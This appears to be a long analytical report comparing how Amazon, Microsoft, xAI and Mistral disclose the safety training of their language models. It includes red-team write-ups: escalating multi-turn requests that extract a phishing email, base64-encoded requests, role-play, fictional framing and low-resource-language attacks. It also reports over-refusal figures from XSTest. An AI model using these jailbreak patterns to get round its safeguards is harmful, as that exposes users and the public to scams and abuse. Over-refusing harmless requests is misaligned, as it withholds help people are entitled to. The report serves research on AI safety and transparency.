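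Nova Forge shows the order of training more concretely than the reports do. A customer who starts from a pretraining checkpoint gets a model that has not been through Nova's SFT and RLHF, so it will lack whatever those steps taught about refusing. The customer has to supply that training, and helping with this is presumably one purpose of the toolkit. A customer with checkpoints from before and after post-training could also send both the same harmful requests and measure the difference. As with Mistral's base and chat models, the difference would reflect all of post-training, but it would still reveal more about the effect of Amazon's training than any figure in the three Nova reports.

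In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that the company was retiring Premier, Omni and other Nova models to concentrate on a single frontier model. On December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a model for programming and office work that customers can download and run on their own hardware. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters. Ergo has its own model card on Hugging Face, which is now a better source than the Nova reports for Amazon's current practice.

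Safety training also matters more to Amazon's customers with Ergo than with Nova. Amazon controlled both Nova's training data and its filters. Customers who run Ergo themselves can leave out the filters, so they need to know how often the model refuses harmful requests on its own.

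## What does Microsoft say about safety training for Phi and for its larger models?

A 2024 paper on Microsoft's small Phi-3 models is the only document in this comparison that is entirely about safety training, and it includes a before-and-after measurement. Microsoft wrote much less about the safety training of the Phi-4 models. In June 2026 it published another detailed account, for a model with about a trillion parameters, but its cards for related models cover safety training in a paragraph or two.

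### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft released Phi-3 in April 2024 in three sizes: mini (3.8 billion parameters), small (7 billion) and medium (14 billion). The mini version can run on a smartphone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker, Portet and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft trained all three to avoid harmful output.

The researchers call their method a "break-fix" cycle. They built safety datasets, trained the model on them and ran benchmarks. They gave the most promising versions to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently of the people who trained the model. They then used the results to identify weaknesses, built new data to address them and repeated the cycle. After several rounds, the researchers concluded that the cycle had reduced many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning usually can.

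Phishing was one of the harms the red team tested, so the fake bank email from the first section can illustrate a full round. The example's details are invented, but the steps come from the paper.

The first step is to build the data. The researchers started with public datasets, including BeaverTails, which Ji and colleagues published in 2023, and one from a 2022 Anthropic paper by Bai and colleagues on training a helpful and harmless assistant. They used GPT-4 to write new responses and a method from Bianchi and colleagues to turn questions into instructions. For example, an original entry might ask how scammers imitate banks and include a clumsy answer. The altered entry would ask for an email that imitates a bank, and GPT-4's response would clearly refuse and give advice on spotting such messages. Phi-3 therefore learned some of its refusals from GPT-4, much as Ministral 3 may have learned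 some from its teacher models.

The researchers then trained the model, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples such as this refusal, and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which might pair the refusal with the scam email. They mixed safety data with ordinary preference data in both stages and tracked general performance to make sure the safety training did not make the model's writing worse.

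Microsoft then ran benchmarks on several versions trained on different data and sent the best ones to the red team. Suppose the model refuses a direct request for a phishing email posing as a bank. A tester could instead ask how banks word their security notices, then request a sample, and finally ask for a link and a deadline. If the model complies at each step, the tester still gets a phishing email.

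The researchers use that failure in the next round by writing conversations that escalate in the same way, but in which the model declines once the purpose is clear. Microsoft used such in-house data for either SFT or DPO, depending on where it worked better.

The paper omits basic quantities such as the number of safety examples, their share of the training data and the number of rounds. It also omits the policy that determined which answers counted as harmful. Without these details, someone could copy the method but not reproduce the model.

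### How the red team attacked Phi-3

The red team tested four combinations of attacker and conversation.

| Attacker | Single request | Conversation of several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Asks for harmful content directly, in English | GPT-4 plays the attacker and keeps asking, over five or eight turns |
| Intermediate | Disguises the request with an encoding such as base64, or adds a well-known jailbreak | Gets the model to answer "yes" to a series of prompts first, or starts harmlessly and escalates |

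The scheme defines a low-skilled attacker as an ordinary chatbot user who asks for harmful content directly, and an intermediate one as someone who tries to get around the model's training. It doesn't include a highly skilled attacker, such as someone who retrains the downloaded model to remove its refusals.

Much of the testing used PyRIT, an open-source Microsoft program that writes prompts, disguises them and scores the answers. Testers checked the scores by hand and corrected mistakes. The red team took its test categories, including fairness, hate speech, sexual content, violence and phishing, from Microsoft's company-wide standard for responsible AI. These did not necessarily match the categories in the training data, which made the test more demanding because the model could fail in areas its trainers had not covered.

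The red team ran the same attacks on other open models (Google's Gemma 7B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Meta's Llama 3), but the paper does not report the results for them. Its comparisons with other developers' models come from benchmarks.

### What the training changed

To measure the effect of the cycle, Haider and colleagues ran a set of the red team's prompts on the Phi-3 models before and after several rounds. Harmful content fell by 75% on average across the categories, which is equivalent to a drop from 40% of answers to 10%. The researchers point out that the percentages are higher than they would be in normal use because the prompts were designed to provoke harm.

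This result puts the paper at level 4 of the disclosure scale, since it compares the same models with and without the safety training. The comparison covers the whole cycle, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from SFT, DPO or the in-house data. The researchers must have had some evidence on this, because they compared versions trained on different data when choosing candidates. The 75% figure may also overstate the improvement, because the red team's findings shaped the training data and the paper does not say whether the researchers kept the final test prompts out of that data.

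The benchmarks show a smaller advantage for Phi-3 over other models. In one Microsoft test, GPT-4 conversed with each model and tried to get it to act against its safety training. Between 10.7% and 12.3% of the Phi-3 samples contained at least some harm, compared with 11.4% for Gemma, 13.0% for Llama 3 and 15.6% for Mistral 7B. When asked to summarize harmful material, Llama 3 did better than all three Phi-3 models. GPT-4 also scored the answers in these tests, and it had written some of the responses used to train Phi-3. If GPT-4 tended to overlook a certain kind of harm, it could have done so in both the training responses and the test scores.

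The researchers also report results from DecodingTrust and ToxiGen, but caution that DecodingTrust mainly measures how well a model understands risks. These results, like Amazon's scores for classifying harmful content, are weak evidence about what the model will write.

### The cost in refusals

XSTest measures needless refusals as well as justified ones. It contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

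| Model | Harmful prompts refused (of 200) | Harmless prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 150 | 58 |
| Phi-3-small | 193 | 66 |
| Phi-3-medium | 158 | 31 |
| Phi-2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 2 |
| Gemma 7B | 191 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 163 | 6 |

Phi-3-small refused almost all the harmful prompts, but also more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Phi-2 and Mistral 7B refused almost none of either kind. Haider and colleagues say that models that refuse more harmful prompts usually refuse more harmless ones too.

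The trade-off is not fixed, since Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but only about a fifth as many harmless ones. The researchers say that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which understates the difference. A customer-service bot built on Phi-3-medium would refuse about one in eight harmless requests of this kind, compared with about one in 40 for Llama 3.

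The safety training probably caused most of the unnecessary refusals, but the paper does not include XSTest scores from before the training to confirm this. Its before-and-after comparison covers only harmful output.

### Other languages and other limits

The first Phi-3 models had no curated multilingual training data, so the red team tested them only in English. Microsoft announced multilingual versions, called Phi-3.5, in August 2024. The red team recruited fluent speakers to test the larger version by hand in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, with English for comparison. The model usually refused direct harmful requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages, though it often refused in English when the request was in another language.

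Testers found one attack that worked in every language. They had the model play a role over several turns, and it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech. The break-fix cycle had therefore left a serious gap, and Haider and colleagues do not report closing it.

A separate test found larger differences between languages. On XSafety, which has about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, the larger Phi-3.5 model refused 88% of them in Spanish but 66% in Chinese and 71% in Japanese. Mistral's Nemo model showed a similar pattern, so part of the gap may come from the translated prompts or from GPT-4, which decided what counted as a refusal. An answer that is not a refusal can also be harmless. The researchers still warn that safety training in English may transfer poorly to other languages, and they did little testing in languages with less training data.

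Microsoft also says that safety training made only some forms of harmful content less likely, that no set of benchmarks captures all of a model's risks, and that developers should add their own filters and tests.

### What remained in the Phi-4 documents

Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, describes the safety data in about one sentence, which cites the same two public datasets and conversion method and mentions in-house data. Nearly the same sentence appears in Microsoft's earlier general technical report on Phi-3 and in its early 2025 report on Phi-4-mini. The Phi-4 report also includes benchmarks and red teaming, but no measurement comparable to the 75% one.

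The model cards also repeat text. The phrase "robust safety post-training approach" appears in the 2024 paper and in the cards for Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini. The cards then name general methods and mention open-source and in-house data. This is enough for level 2. The repeated text could be accurate if the method stayed the same, but readers can't tell whether it did.

The card for Phi-4-reasoning, an April 2025 version that writes out its thinking, gives more detail. Microsoft says it taught safety through SFT, using responses that a language model wrote to follow the company's safety guidelines. The card lists the guidelines' topics, which include handling sensitive subjects and keeping the chain of thought confidential. Microsoft then made a "plus" version with reinforcement learning on math problems. As with Mistral's Magistral, this raises the question of whether reasoning training weakened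 any refusals.

The Phi models are small, and none was among the most capable models of its time. The Phi-3 team relied on a stronger model, GPT-4, to write training data. Haider and colleagues justified the release by arguing that Phi-3 added little risk because larger and more advanced models were already available. Microsoft probably also gave competitors little help by explaining how it trained such a small model. Its openness about Phi-3 is therefore weak evidence of what it would disclose about a frontier model, because that model's training methods would be more useful to competitors and its weaknesses could do more damage.

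### A retrained DeepSeek model

Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's larger models, first worked with DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. R1 would not answer questions on some topics, and in April 2025 Microsoft AI released a retrained version called MAI-DS-R1. According to Microsoft's description, as reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI, the aim was to fill gaps in R1's information and reduce its risks while preserving its reasoning.

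The training had to make the model refuse more in some areas and less in others. Microsoft used 110,000 safety and noncompliance examples, about 24% of the total, from the SFT data for Tulu 3, an open project by the Allen Institute for AI. The other 350,000 or so were Microsoft's own multilingual examples on topics where people had reported bias. Microsoft says the new model answers most of the questions that R1 blocked and does better on safety benchmarks than R1-1776, a version of R1 that the search company Perplexity had retrained for a similar purpose.

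This description falls between levels 2 and 3 because it gives the source and amount of the data but little about the procedure. It is still unusually easy to build on, because researchers can read the public Tulu 3 data and compare R1 with MAI-DS-R1 on the same harmful requests. However, that comparison would not separate the effects of the two datasets.

A later data summary, dated December 12, 2025, is less helpful because Microsoft (2025) entered "Not applicable" for text training data, even though the model was retrained on hundreds of thousands of text examples. Microsoft stopped hosting the model in February 2026, but people can still download the weights, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*.

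The division's next language model, MAI-1-preview, was the first it trained from scratch. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Launches Public Testing of First In-House Foundation Model* reports that Microsoft opened it to public testing on the comparison site LMArena in August 2025. The company said it had used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train the model. It is unclear whether Microsoft ever published a model card or described the model's safety training.

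### MAI-Thinking-1 and the safety gate

Microsoft published far more about its next reasoning model. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token. Microsoft did not train the model on the outputs of other companies' models, so, unlike Phi-3, it could not learn refusals by copying GPT-4.

Microsoft first trained three specialist models, one for science and math, one for coding and software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on examples from all three. The helpfulness and safety specialist supplied 33% of the examples but only 2% of the text, because the other two wrote much longer chains of reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning further improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals.

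The safety data consists of harmful prompts and borderline prompts. Harmful prompts call for a full refusal, or a partial one that declines the unsafe portion and offers an alternative. The harmful prompts came from outside vendors, internal red-teaming exercises and automated attacks. Borderline prompts, such as a bank employee's question about the warning signs of phishing, touch on a sensitive subject but deserve an answer.

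During reinforcement learning, AI judges gave each response three scores: one for whether it broke Microsoft's policies, one for whether it helped as much as it should have, and one for tone, including whether the model lectured the user. A needless refusal lowered the helpfulness score.

Microsoft also had a general reward model, trained on human preferences, and had to decide how to combine its score with those of the judges. The Amazon section showed how a well-written scam email can beat a refusal when the reward is a weighted sum. Microsoft AI found evidence of this problem. When it checked responses that broke its policies, the reward model had given 87.8% of them a score of 3 or more on a scale of 1 to 5. Its solution was a gate:

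- If the safety judge finds a policy violation, the response gets the lowest possible reward.
- Otherwise, the reward is a weighted average of the scores.

Under this rule, the scam email ranks below an acceptable refusal, however well it is written and however the weights are set. This is the clearest explanation in the four developers' documents of how training handles conflicts between safety and other goals.

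The gate depends on the judge being accurate. If the judge misses a violation, the response can still earn a high reward. If it wrongly flags a helpful answer about phishing, that answer gets the minimum reward, while a needless refusal loses only some of its score. Wrongly flagging such answers could make the model too cautious, which the borderline prompts are meant to prevent. Microsoft AI gives no error rate for the judge in its account of the gate.

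### Rewards for knowing when to hedge

The same report describes training for honesty, which Microsoft defines as answering correctly when the model knows the answer and hedging when it does not. The training questions ranged from well-known facts to obscure ones, and some contained a false assumption. A judge compared each response with a reference answer and placed it in one of five groups. The report gives only a rough order for the rewards, so the numbers in the table are invented.

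| Response | Microsoft's description of the reward | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | Highest | 1 |
| Hedged and correct | Reduced | 0.5 |
| No answer attempted | Neutral | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | Not described | −0.5 |
| Confident and wrong | Steepest penalty | −2 |

If the model has a probability p of being right, a confident answer earns p − 2(1 − p) on average, or 3p − 2. A hedged answer earns 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p), or p − 0.5. With these values, the model does best by not answering when p is below 50%, hedging between 50% and 75%, and answering confidently above 75%. Different values would move these thresholds and so change how often the finished model admits to being unsure.

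Like Amazon's work on veracity, this training does not directly address the lying under pressure that MASK measures.

### The break-fix method at a larger scale

Microsoft AI's process for MAI-Thinking-1 was similar to "break-fix", though the company does not use that term. In 15 rounds during development, internal testers ran more than 2,170 scenarios of five to ten turns each. Several patterns kept working against the model, including fictional framing, claims to be a professional, and repeated requests to expand an answer that the model had hedged. After finding that fictional framing drew out self-harm content, the developers built a set of such prompts and used it to expand the data for SFT and reinforcement learning.

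Microsoft's AI Red Team and contractors from outside the development team also tested the model. They found that it provided content in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to provide in English. The Phi-3 researchers had warned about this weakness two years earlier. The developers translated successful English attacks into the affected languages and trained the model on the translations. Microsoft AI says this closed much of the gap, but gives no figure and admits that less common languages remain a problem.

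Across the highest-priority categories, the attack success rate fell by about 22% between the version before these fixes and the final candidate. Jailbreak success fell by about 44%, and the success of attacks related to mental health fell by about 20%. These are relative changes, so the 22% could mean a drop from 50% to 39% or from 5% to 3.9%. They also can't be compared with Phi-3's 75%, because the prompts and starting points differed. Other training may also have changed between the two versions. The report is therefore a very strong example of level 3, but it does not isolate the effect of safety training well enough for level 4.

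On a separate set of about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, simple attacks on Microsoft's model succeeded 4.4% of the time, combined attacks 17.6%, and attacks that adapted to the model's answers 26.8%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 5.7%, 15.0% and 26.4%. The results for other companies' models also reflect those companies' filters. If Microsoft tested its own model without filters, the comparison understates how well its training worked.

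The internal red teaming did not cover agents that use software tools, although Microsoft promotes the model for such work. Microsoft also left out formal tests of whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Amazon and xAI had reported such tests for some of their models.

MAI-Thinking-1 is much larger than any Phi model, so Microsoft's openness extended beyond small models. But MAI-Thinking-1 was not at the frontier. The report says that the model "does not lead the field", and human raters in blind comparisons preferred Claude Opus 4.6 over it by 52% to 43%.

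### Thinner cards for related models

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives almost no information about this training. On safety, it mentions the company's principles and refers readers to the technical report. Its entries for the acceptable use policy and the summary of public data read "The provider has not supplied this information", although Microsoft is the provider. The model's page in Microsoft's Azure catalog, *MAI Thinking 1*, adds that post-training combined reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on model-written answers.

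The technical report is also of limited use for understanding related models. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) describes a smaller programming model, released on June 2, that Microsoft built from a copy of MAI-Thinking-1 saved before helpfulness and safety training began. The programming model therefore did not inherit the results of the safety gate and needed its own safety training.

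The card's one sentence on that training says that Microsoft applied "alignment techniques" during phases including SFT and reinforcement learning to encourage safe responses and discourage harmful ones. This barely reaches level 2, because it connects two methods with a safety aim but does not explain what Microsoft did. The card is more specific about training for programming, which used about 2 million synthetic tasks and more than 150,000 practice environments. Some of the safety tests ran with filters on, so they did not measure the model alone.

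Ten weeks later, Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) repeated the safety paragraph with only the punctuation changed. The new model could also read images, which can carry harmful requests or hidden instructions, but neither the paragraph on safety training nor the one on safety tests mentions images.

Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) is more informative. It covers a version of the first programming model, which Microsoft retrained in July to find and repair security flaws. Microsoft used internal safety data and trained the model to carry out defensive tasks but not offensive ones, such as deploying malware. It also trained the model "to forget content" that could help with weapons, violence, self-harm or harm to children. A model that has only learned to refuse may still know how to make a weapon, and a jailbreak can bring that knowledge out. If the forgetting worked,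 a jailbreak would have less to bring out. But Microsoft does not explain how it made the model forget or report how much the model forgot.

The card also states that the benchmarks used a version with safety training in its weights. The model scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, which tests whether it can write working attacks. It may have lacked the ability, or its safety training may have made it refuse. Testing a copy without that training would show which.

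In September 2026, Microsoft opened a consultation on a code of conduct for its models, announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). A final code could help outsiders judge what the safety training is meant to achieve. Two months later, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) introduced a new generation of models, including MAI Code 2 and MAI Cyber 2 Flash. Microsoft says that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. That puts it much closer to the frontier than any Phi model was, so what Microsoft publishes about MAI Code 2's safety training will be a better test of the company's openness than the Phi-3 paper.

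## How do the four developers compare?

Microsoft has published the most informative single document on safety training, followed by xAI, Amazon and Mistral. If only their latest documents are compared, xAI and Microsoft tie for first, Mistral is third and Amazon is last. The table rates each company's most informative document and its latest one on the 0 to 4 scale from the first section.

| Document | Date | Methods named | Tied to safety? | Data and procedure described? | Effect measured? | Level |
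|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, fullest: Grok 4.20 card | April 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning, safe completions, penalties for bad behavior | Yes | Yes, without amounts | No | 3 |
| xAI, latest: Grok 4.6 card | August 2026 | SFT, RLHF, verifiable rewards, model grading | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Mistral, fullest: Ministral 3 paper | 2026 | SFT, online DPO, reinforcement learning | No | Not for safety | No | 1 |
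| Mistral, latest: Large 4 announcement | October 2026 | Reinforcement learning | No | No | No | 1 |
| Amazon, fullest: first Nova report | December 2024 | SFT, RLHF | Yes | Partly | No | 2 |
| Amazon, latest: Nova 2 report | December 2025 | None | No | No | No | 0 |
| Microsoft, fullest: Phi-3 safety paper | 2024 | SFT, DPO | Yes | Yes, without amounts | Yes | 4 |
| Microsoft, fullest for a large model: MAI-Thinking-1 report | June 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning with a safety gate | Yes | Yes | Not separately | 3 |
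| Microsoft, latest: MAI-Code-1.1-Flash card | August 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No | 2 |

The table does not rate the documentation of three recent releases: Grok 4.7, Microsoft's MAI Code 2 and Amazon's Ergo. Ergo is the most important omission, because it has its own model card and Amazon's Nova 2 report is a year old.

### Reasons for the levels

The Grok 4.20 card is at level 3 because xAI describes a sequence of training steps and the kinds of data it used. The Grok 4.6 card is at level 2 because a single sentence connects named methods with refusing harmful requests. Mistral's Ministral 3 paper is at level 1 because its detailed recipe includes nothing about safety. The Large 4 announcement is also at level 1 because Mistral mentions reinforcement learning without linking it to refusals.

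Amazon's first Nova report is at level 2 because it names SFT and RLHF as safety training methods. The main text of the Nova 2 report is at level 0 because it names no such method. The Phi-3 paper is at level 4 because Microsoft compared the same models before and after safety training and found 75% less harmful output. The MAI-Thinking-1 report is at level 3 because Microsoft explains the data and rewards in detail, but other changes to the model may have contributed to the improvement it reports. The MAI-Code-1.1-Flash card barely reaches level 2, with one sentence on "alignment techniques".

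Careful readers could disagree about several of these levels. The closest call is between the Grok 4.20 card and the first Nova report. A generous reader might put the Nova report at level 3, because Amazon describes a separate reward model for responsible AI and explains how failed tests led to new training examples. Since neither company says how much data it used or how it scored the answers, a stricter reader might put both documents at level 2. xAI and Amazon would be tied in either case.

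The Phi-3 paper's rating depends on what counts as isolating the effect of training. It would be at level 3 if the standard required a separate result for each method, or test prompts known to be independent of the training data. A more lenient standard might raise MAI-Thinking-1 to level 4 for its before-and-after figures on jailbreaks.

The Nova 2 report's rating could change the most. Nova 2 would be at level 2 if the report's reference to the first report means that the earlier description still applies. The rating in the table excludes this reference because Amazon does not list what it has changed since the first report.

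### Differences within each company

Levels vary almost as much within companies as between them. Within a year, xAI went from level 1 for Grok 4 to level 3 for Grok 4.20, then down to level 2 for the next two cards. Amazon's Nova reports went from level 2 to level 1 at most, then to 0. However, Amazon gave a level 2 answer on an OECD form a month before the Nova 2 report. Microsoft published a level 3 report on MAI-Thinking-1 together with a model card that contains almost nothing about the model's safety training. Only Mistral has been consistent, at level 0 or 1.

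Knowing who developed a model is therefore a poor guide to what its documentation will contain. The variation also makes some explanations for missing details less convincing. xAI has described its safety training step by step, and Microsoft has described how it combines rewards, so neither can have a fixed rule against publishing such information.

### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

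*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into building a model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

The researchers invited 23 companies to submit reports on their flagship models as of May 2025. Amazon was one of seven that did. xAI and Mistral did not, so the researchers compiled reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Microsoft declined to take part and has no score. Two people scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

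Amazon received 39 points for Nova Premier, just below the average of about 41. xAI received 14 for Grok 3 and shared last place with the image generator Midjourney. Mistral received 17 or 18 for Mistral Medium 3, judging by its results in each group of indicators. IBM came first with 95.

Only a few indicators come close to safety training. The table gives the results from the three companies' individual reports.

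| Indicator | Amazon | Mistral | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all stages of training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains the objective of each stage | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lists the safeguards added in post-training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matches those safeguards to risks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Measures the effect of the safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Releases the code and prompts for that measurement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Amazon disclosed more about Premier's safety training to Stanford CRFM, the center that publishes the index, than in Premier's own report. It listed four stages: pretraining, SFT, training a reward model on human preferences, and a final stage of DPO and PPO meant to align the model with those preferences "in both quality and responsibility". It also said it had trained its responsible-AI reward model on data annotated in-house. Amazon's submission to CRFM reaches level 2.

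In its list of safeguards, Amazon says it made the Nova models resistant to customer fine-tuning that could undo their original safety training. Amazon's accounts of the models described earlier don't mention this safeguard, and the company gives no method or result for it.

The index's indicator on the effect of safeguards comes closest to level 4. To earn the point, a company must publish results from risk tests run before and after adding the safeguards. In Stanford's invented example, attacks seeking misinformation succeed 80% of the time before and 2% after. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned this point, and no company earned the one for releasing the code and prompts. However, a company could earn the first point without isolating the effect of its safety training. Stanford accepted Amazon's list of post-training safeguards, which included input and output filters and image watermarks.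 A before-and-after test of everything on such a list would measure the filters along with the training.

Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a Mistral help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral also says on the page that it keeps its training logic proprietary. This is a more direct explanation than anything in Mistral's technical papers, although the company later published a good deal of training logic in the Ministral 3 paper. Stanford gave Mistral no credit for its moderation service, because a separate classifier is not a safeguard added to the model in post-training. Mistral's only point among the safeguard indicators was for protecting its weights from theft.

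xAI got no points in that group. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* cites a draft of xAI's Risk Management Framework that lists "refusal training" as a possible safeguard. The draft applied only to future models, so it did not count for Grok 3. The decision seems right, since a company that says it may use a method has not disclosed using it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their overall safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every area. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall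 score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

The index covers nine companies, including xAI and Mistral but not Amazon or Microsoft. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' positions on a public leaderboard and their continued investment in frontier models. It also made sure that North America, Europe and Asia were all represented.

| Area | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D− | F |
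| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D | F |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D− |
| Overall | F (0.65) | F (0.33) |

Mistral came last. xAI fell from fourth place in the previous edition to seventh. Anthropic had the highest score, 2.66, and a B+ for information sharing.

xAI's fall is a useful test of what the index measures. The company published its fullest account of safety training, the Grok 4.20 card, in April 2026, within the period the evidence covers, yet its overall grade dropped from a D to an F. The reviewers had other concerns. They criticized "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, the lack of anyone with clear authority over its safety framework, and reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first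 time.

None of the index's 37 indicators covers how a company trains its models to refuse or to be honest. The ten on information sharing cover subjects such as system prompts, the reporting of serious incidents, and whether a company has signed voluntary agreements or endorsed a statement on superintelligence. The closest indicator is on behavior specifications, which explain how a model is supposed to act and so give the aim of safety training but not the method. Companies also get credit for good results on safety benchmarks, but those results depend on the model's behavior, not on what its developer has disclosed.

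The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information, so it often can't tell whether a company with a low grade does little safety work or just discloses little about it.

### Indexes of openness and training data

The European Open Source AI Index rates models on criteria such as whether the developer has released the weights, training data and code, and whether it has published a paper or data sheet. The criterion closest to safety training is "End User Model Data", which covers the data used in post-training.

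Mistral and Microsoft do equally badly on that criterion. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page credits Mistral with open weights and a permissive license, but reports no information on fine-tuning data, no training code and no paper. It says the model card is mostly about running the model, but links to a card from a different company, MiniMax, so that judgment may be about the wrong document. The index's *Phi* page, which covers Phi-4 and its reasoning version, says Microsoft released no post-training datasets and made only "very generic claims" about them.

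The index is harsher than the disclosure scale because it requires downloadable data or details of that data, while the scale also gives credit for explaining a method, as Microsoft does in the Phi-4-reasoning card.

xAI appears near the bottom of a list that the European Open Source AI Index seems to have sorted by openness. The listed model is Grok 2, which is much older than any Grok model in the table above. Amazon's Nova models have closed weights, so they are outside the subject of the index.

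AI Accountability Lab, a research group, grades sections of the public training data summaries that developers publish under EU rules. For the section labeled "Document", the lab's *Phi-4* (2026) page gives Microsoft about 87 out of 100 for transparency, and its *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) page gives Amazon about 88. Nova 2 Lite belongs to the family whose technical report is at level 0. Amazon's 88 is compatible with that level 0 because a company can complete a form about its data sources and still leave out how it taught the model to refuse.

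### Why the rankings differ

| Measure | Microsoft | xAI | Amazon | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of fullest document | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Level of latest document | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Stanford's index, out of 100 | Not scored | 14 | 39 | 17 or 18 |
| Stanford's six indicators closest to safety training | Not scored | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| AI Safety Index, overall score | Not scored | 0.65 | Not scored | 0.33 |

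xAI has the largest discrepancy, and timing accounts for much of it. Stanford scored Grok 3, which came out before any of the Grok cards in the first table. For that model, Stanford's finding agrees with the earlier sections: xAI had published nothing comparable on safety training. The Grok 4.20 card would have a good case for at least the point for listing safeguards added in post-training.

Stanford's index also covers far more than safety training. A developer that fully disclosed its safety training and nothing else would earn about six of the 100 points. Mistral's small lead over xAI comes from other topics. Mistral earned three of seven points on monitoring models after release, where xAI earned none, and four of five on safeguards for customers, where xAI earned two. But xAI earned three of four points on explaining how its model should behave, where Mistral earned none.

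Amazon's score is higher partly because it participated. It scored 12 in 2023, when the researchers used only information that companies had already made public. It scored 41 in 2024, when companies wrote their own reports, and 39 in 2025. These points reflect real disclosures, because Stanford publishes the reports, but a customer who read only Amazon's technical report on Premier would miss some of them. Mistral lost 37 points between 2024 and 2025, after it stopped submitting a report. Changes to the indicators may also have lowered its score, since 55 of the 100 were new and many of the rest were stricter.

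Like the first table, the AI Safety Index ranks xAI above Mistral, but for different reasons. xAI had a published safety framework and some tests of dangerous capabilities, while the reviewers found no framework from Mistral and little risk assessment to grade. The index's indicators did not include either company's description of its post-training.

The outside scores can't be used to check Microsoft's top rating in the table. Stanford's index and the AI Safety Index don't cover the company, and the two projects that cover Phi-4 grade the openness of the model's data. The Phi-3 paper includes the kind of before-and-after comparison that earns credit in Stanford's index, but the index scores only a company's current flagship, and Phi-3 was a small model from 2024.

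## What does the law require these developers to disclose?

None of the EU and US state laws described here requires developers to tell the public how they do safety training. The EU AI Act comes closest by requiring developers of the most powerful models to describe their "alignment and fine-tuning" to regulators. The US state laws concern catastrophic risks and let each developer decide how much to say about training.

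| Rule | Applies from | Requires an account of safety training? | Who reads the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | August 2025 | Yes, for the most powerful models | Regulators, on request |
| EU AI Act: information for customers | August 2025 | No | Companies that build on the model |
| EU AI Act: summary of training content | August 2025 | No | Anyone |
| EU Code of Practice: safety chapter | Voluntary | Yes, in a report on risks | The EU's AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
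| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No | Anyone |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Anyone |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | No, but auditors may need evidence of it | Anyone, with redactions |

### What EU regulators can ask to see

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models cover large language models like the ones in this report. They have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. These would include Grok 4 and Nova Premier if their developers offered them there.

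A developer must keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must include training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimize for. The main text of Amazon's Nova 2 report would not be enough, because it names no safety training method. An account of how Amazon weighed safety against quality in its rewards would come much closer.

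The Act is more explicit about models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For these models, the documentation must also describe red teaming and "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", where applicable. On any ordinary reading, that phrase includes safety training. A detailed description could reach level 3 of the disclosure scale, but regulators must keep it confidential.

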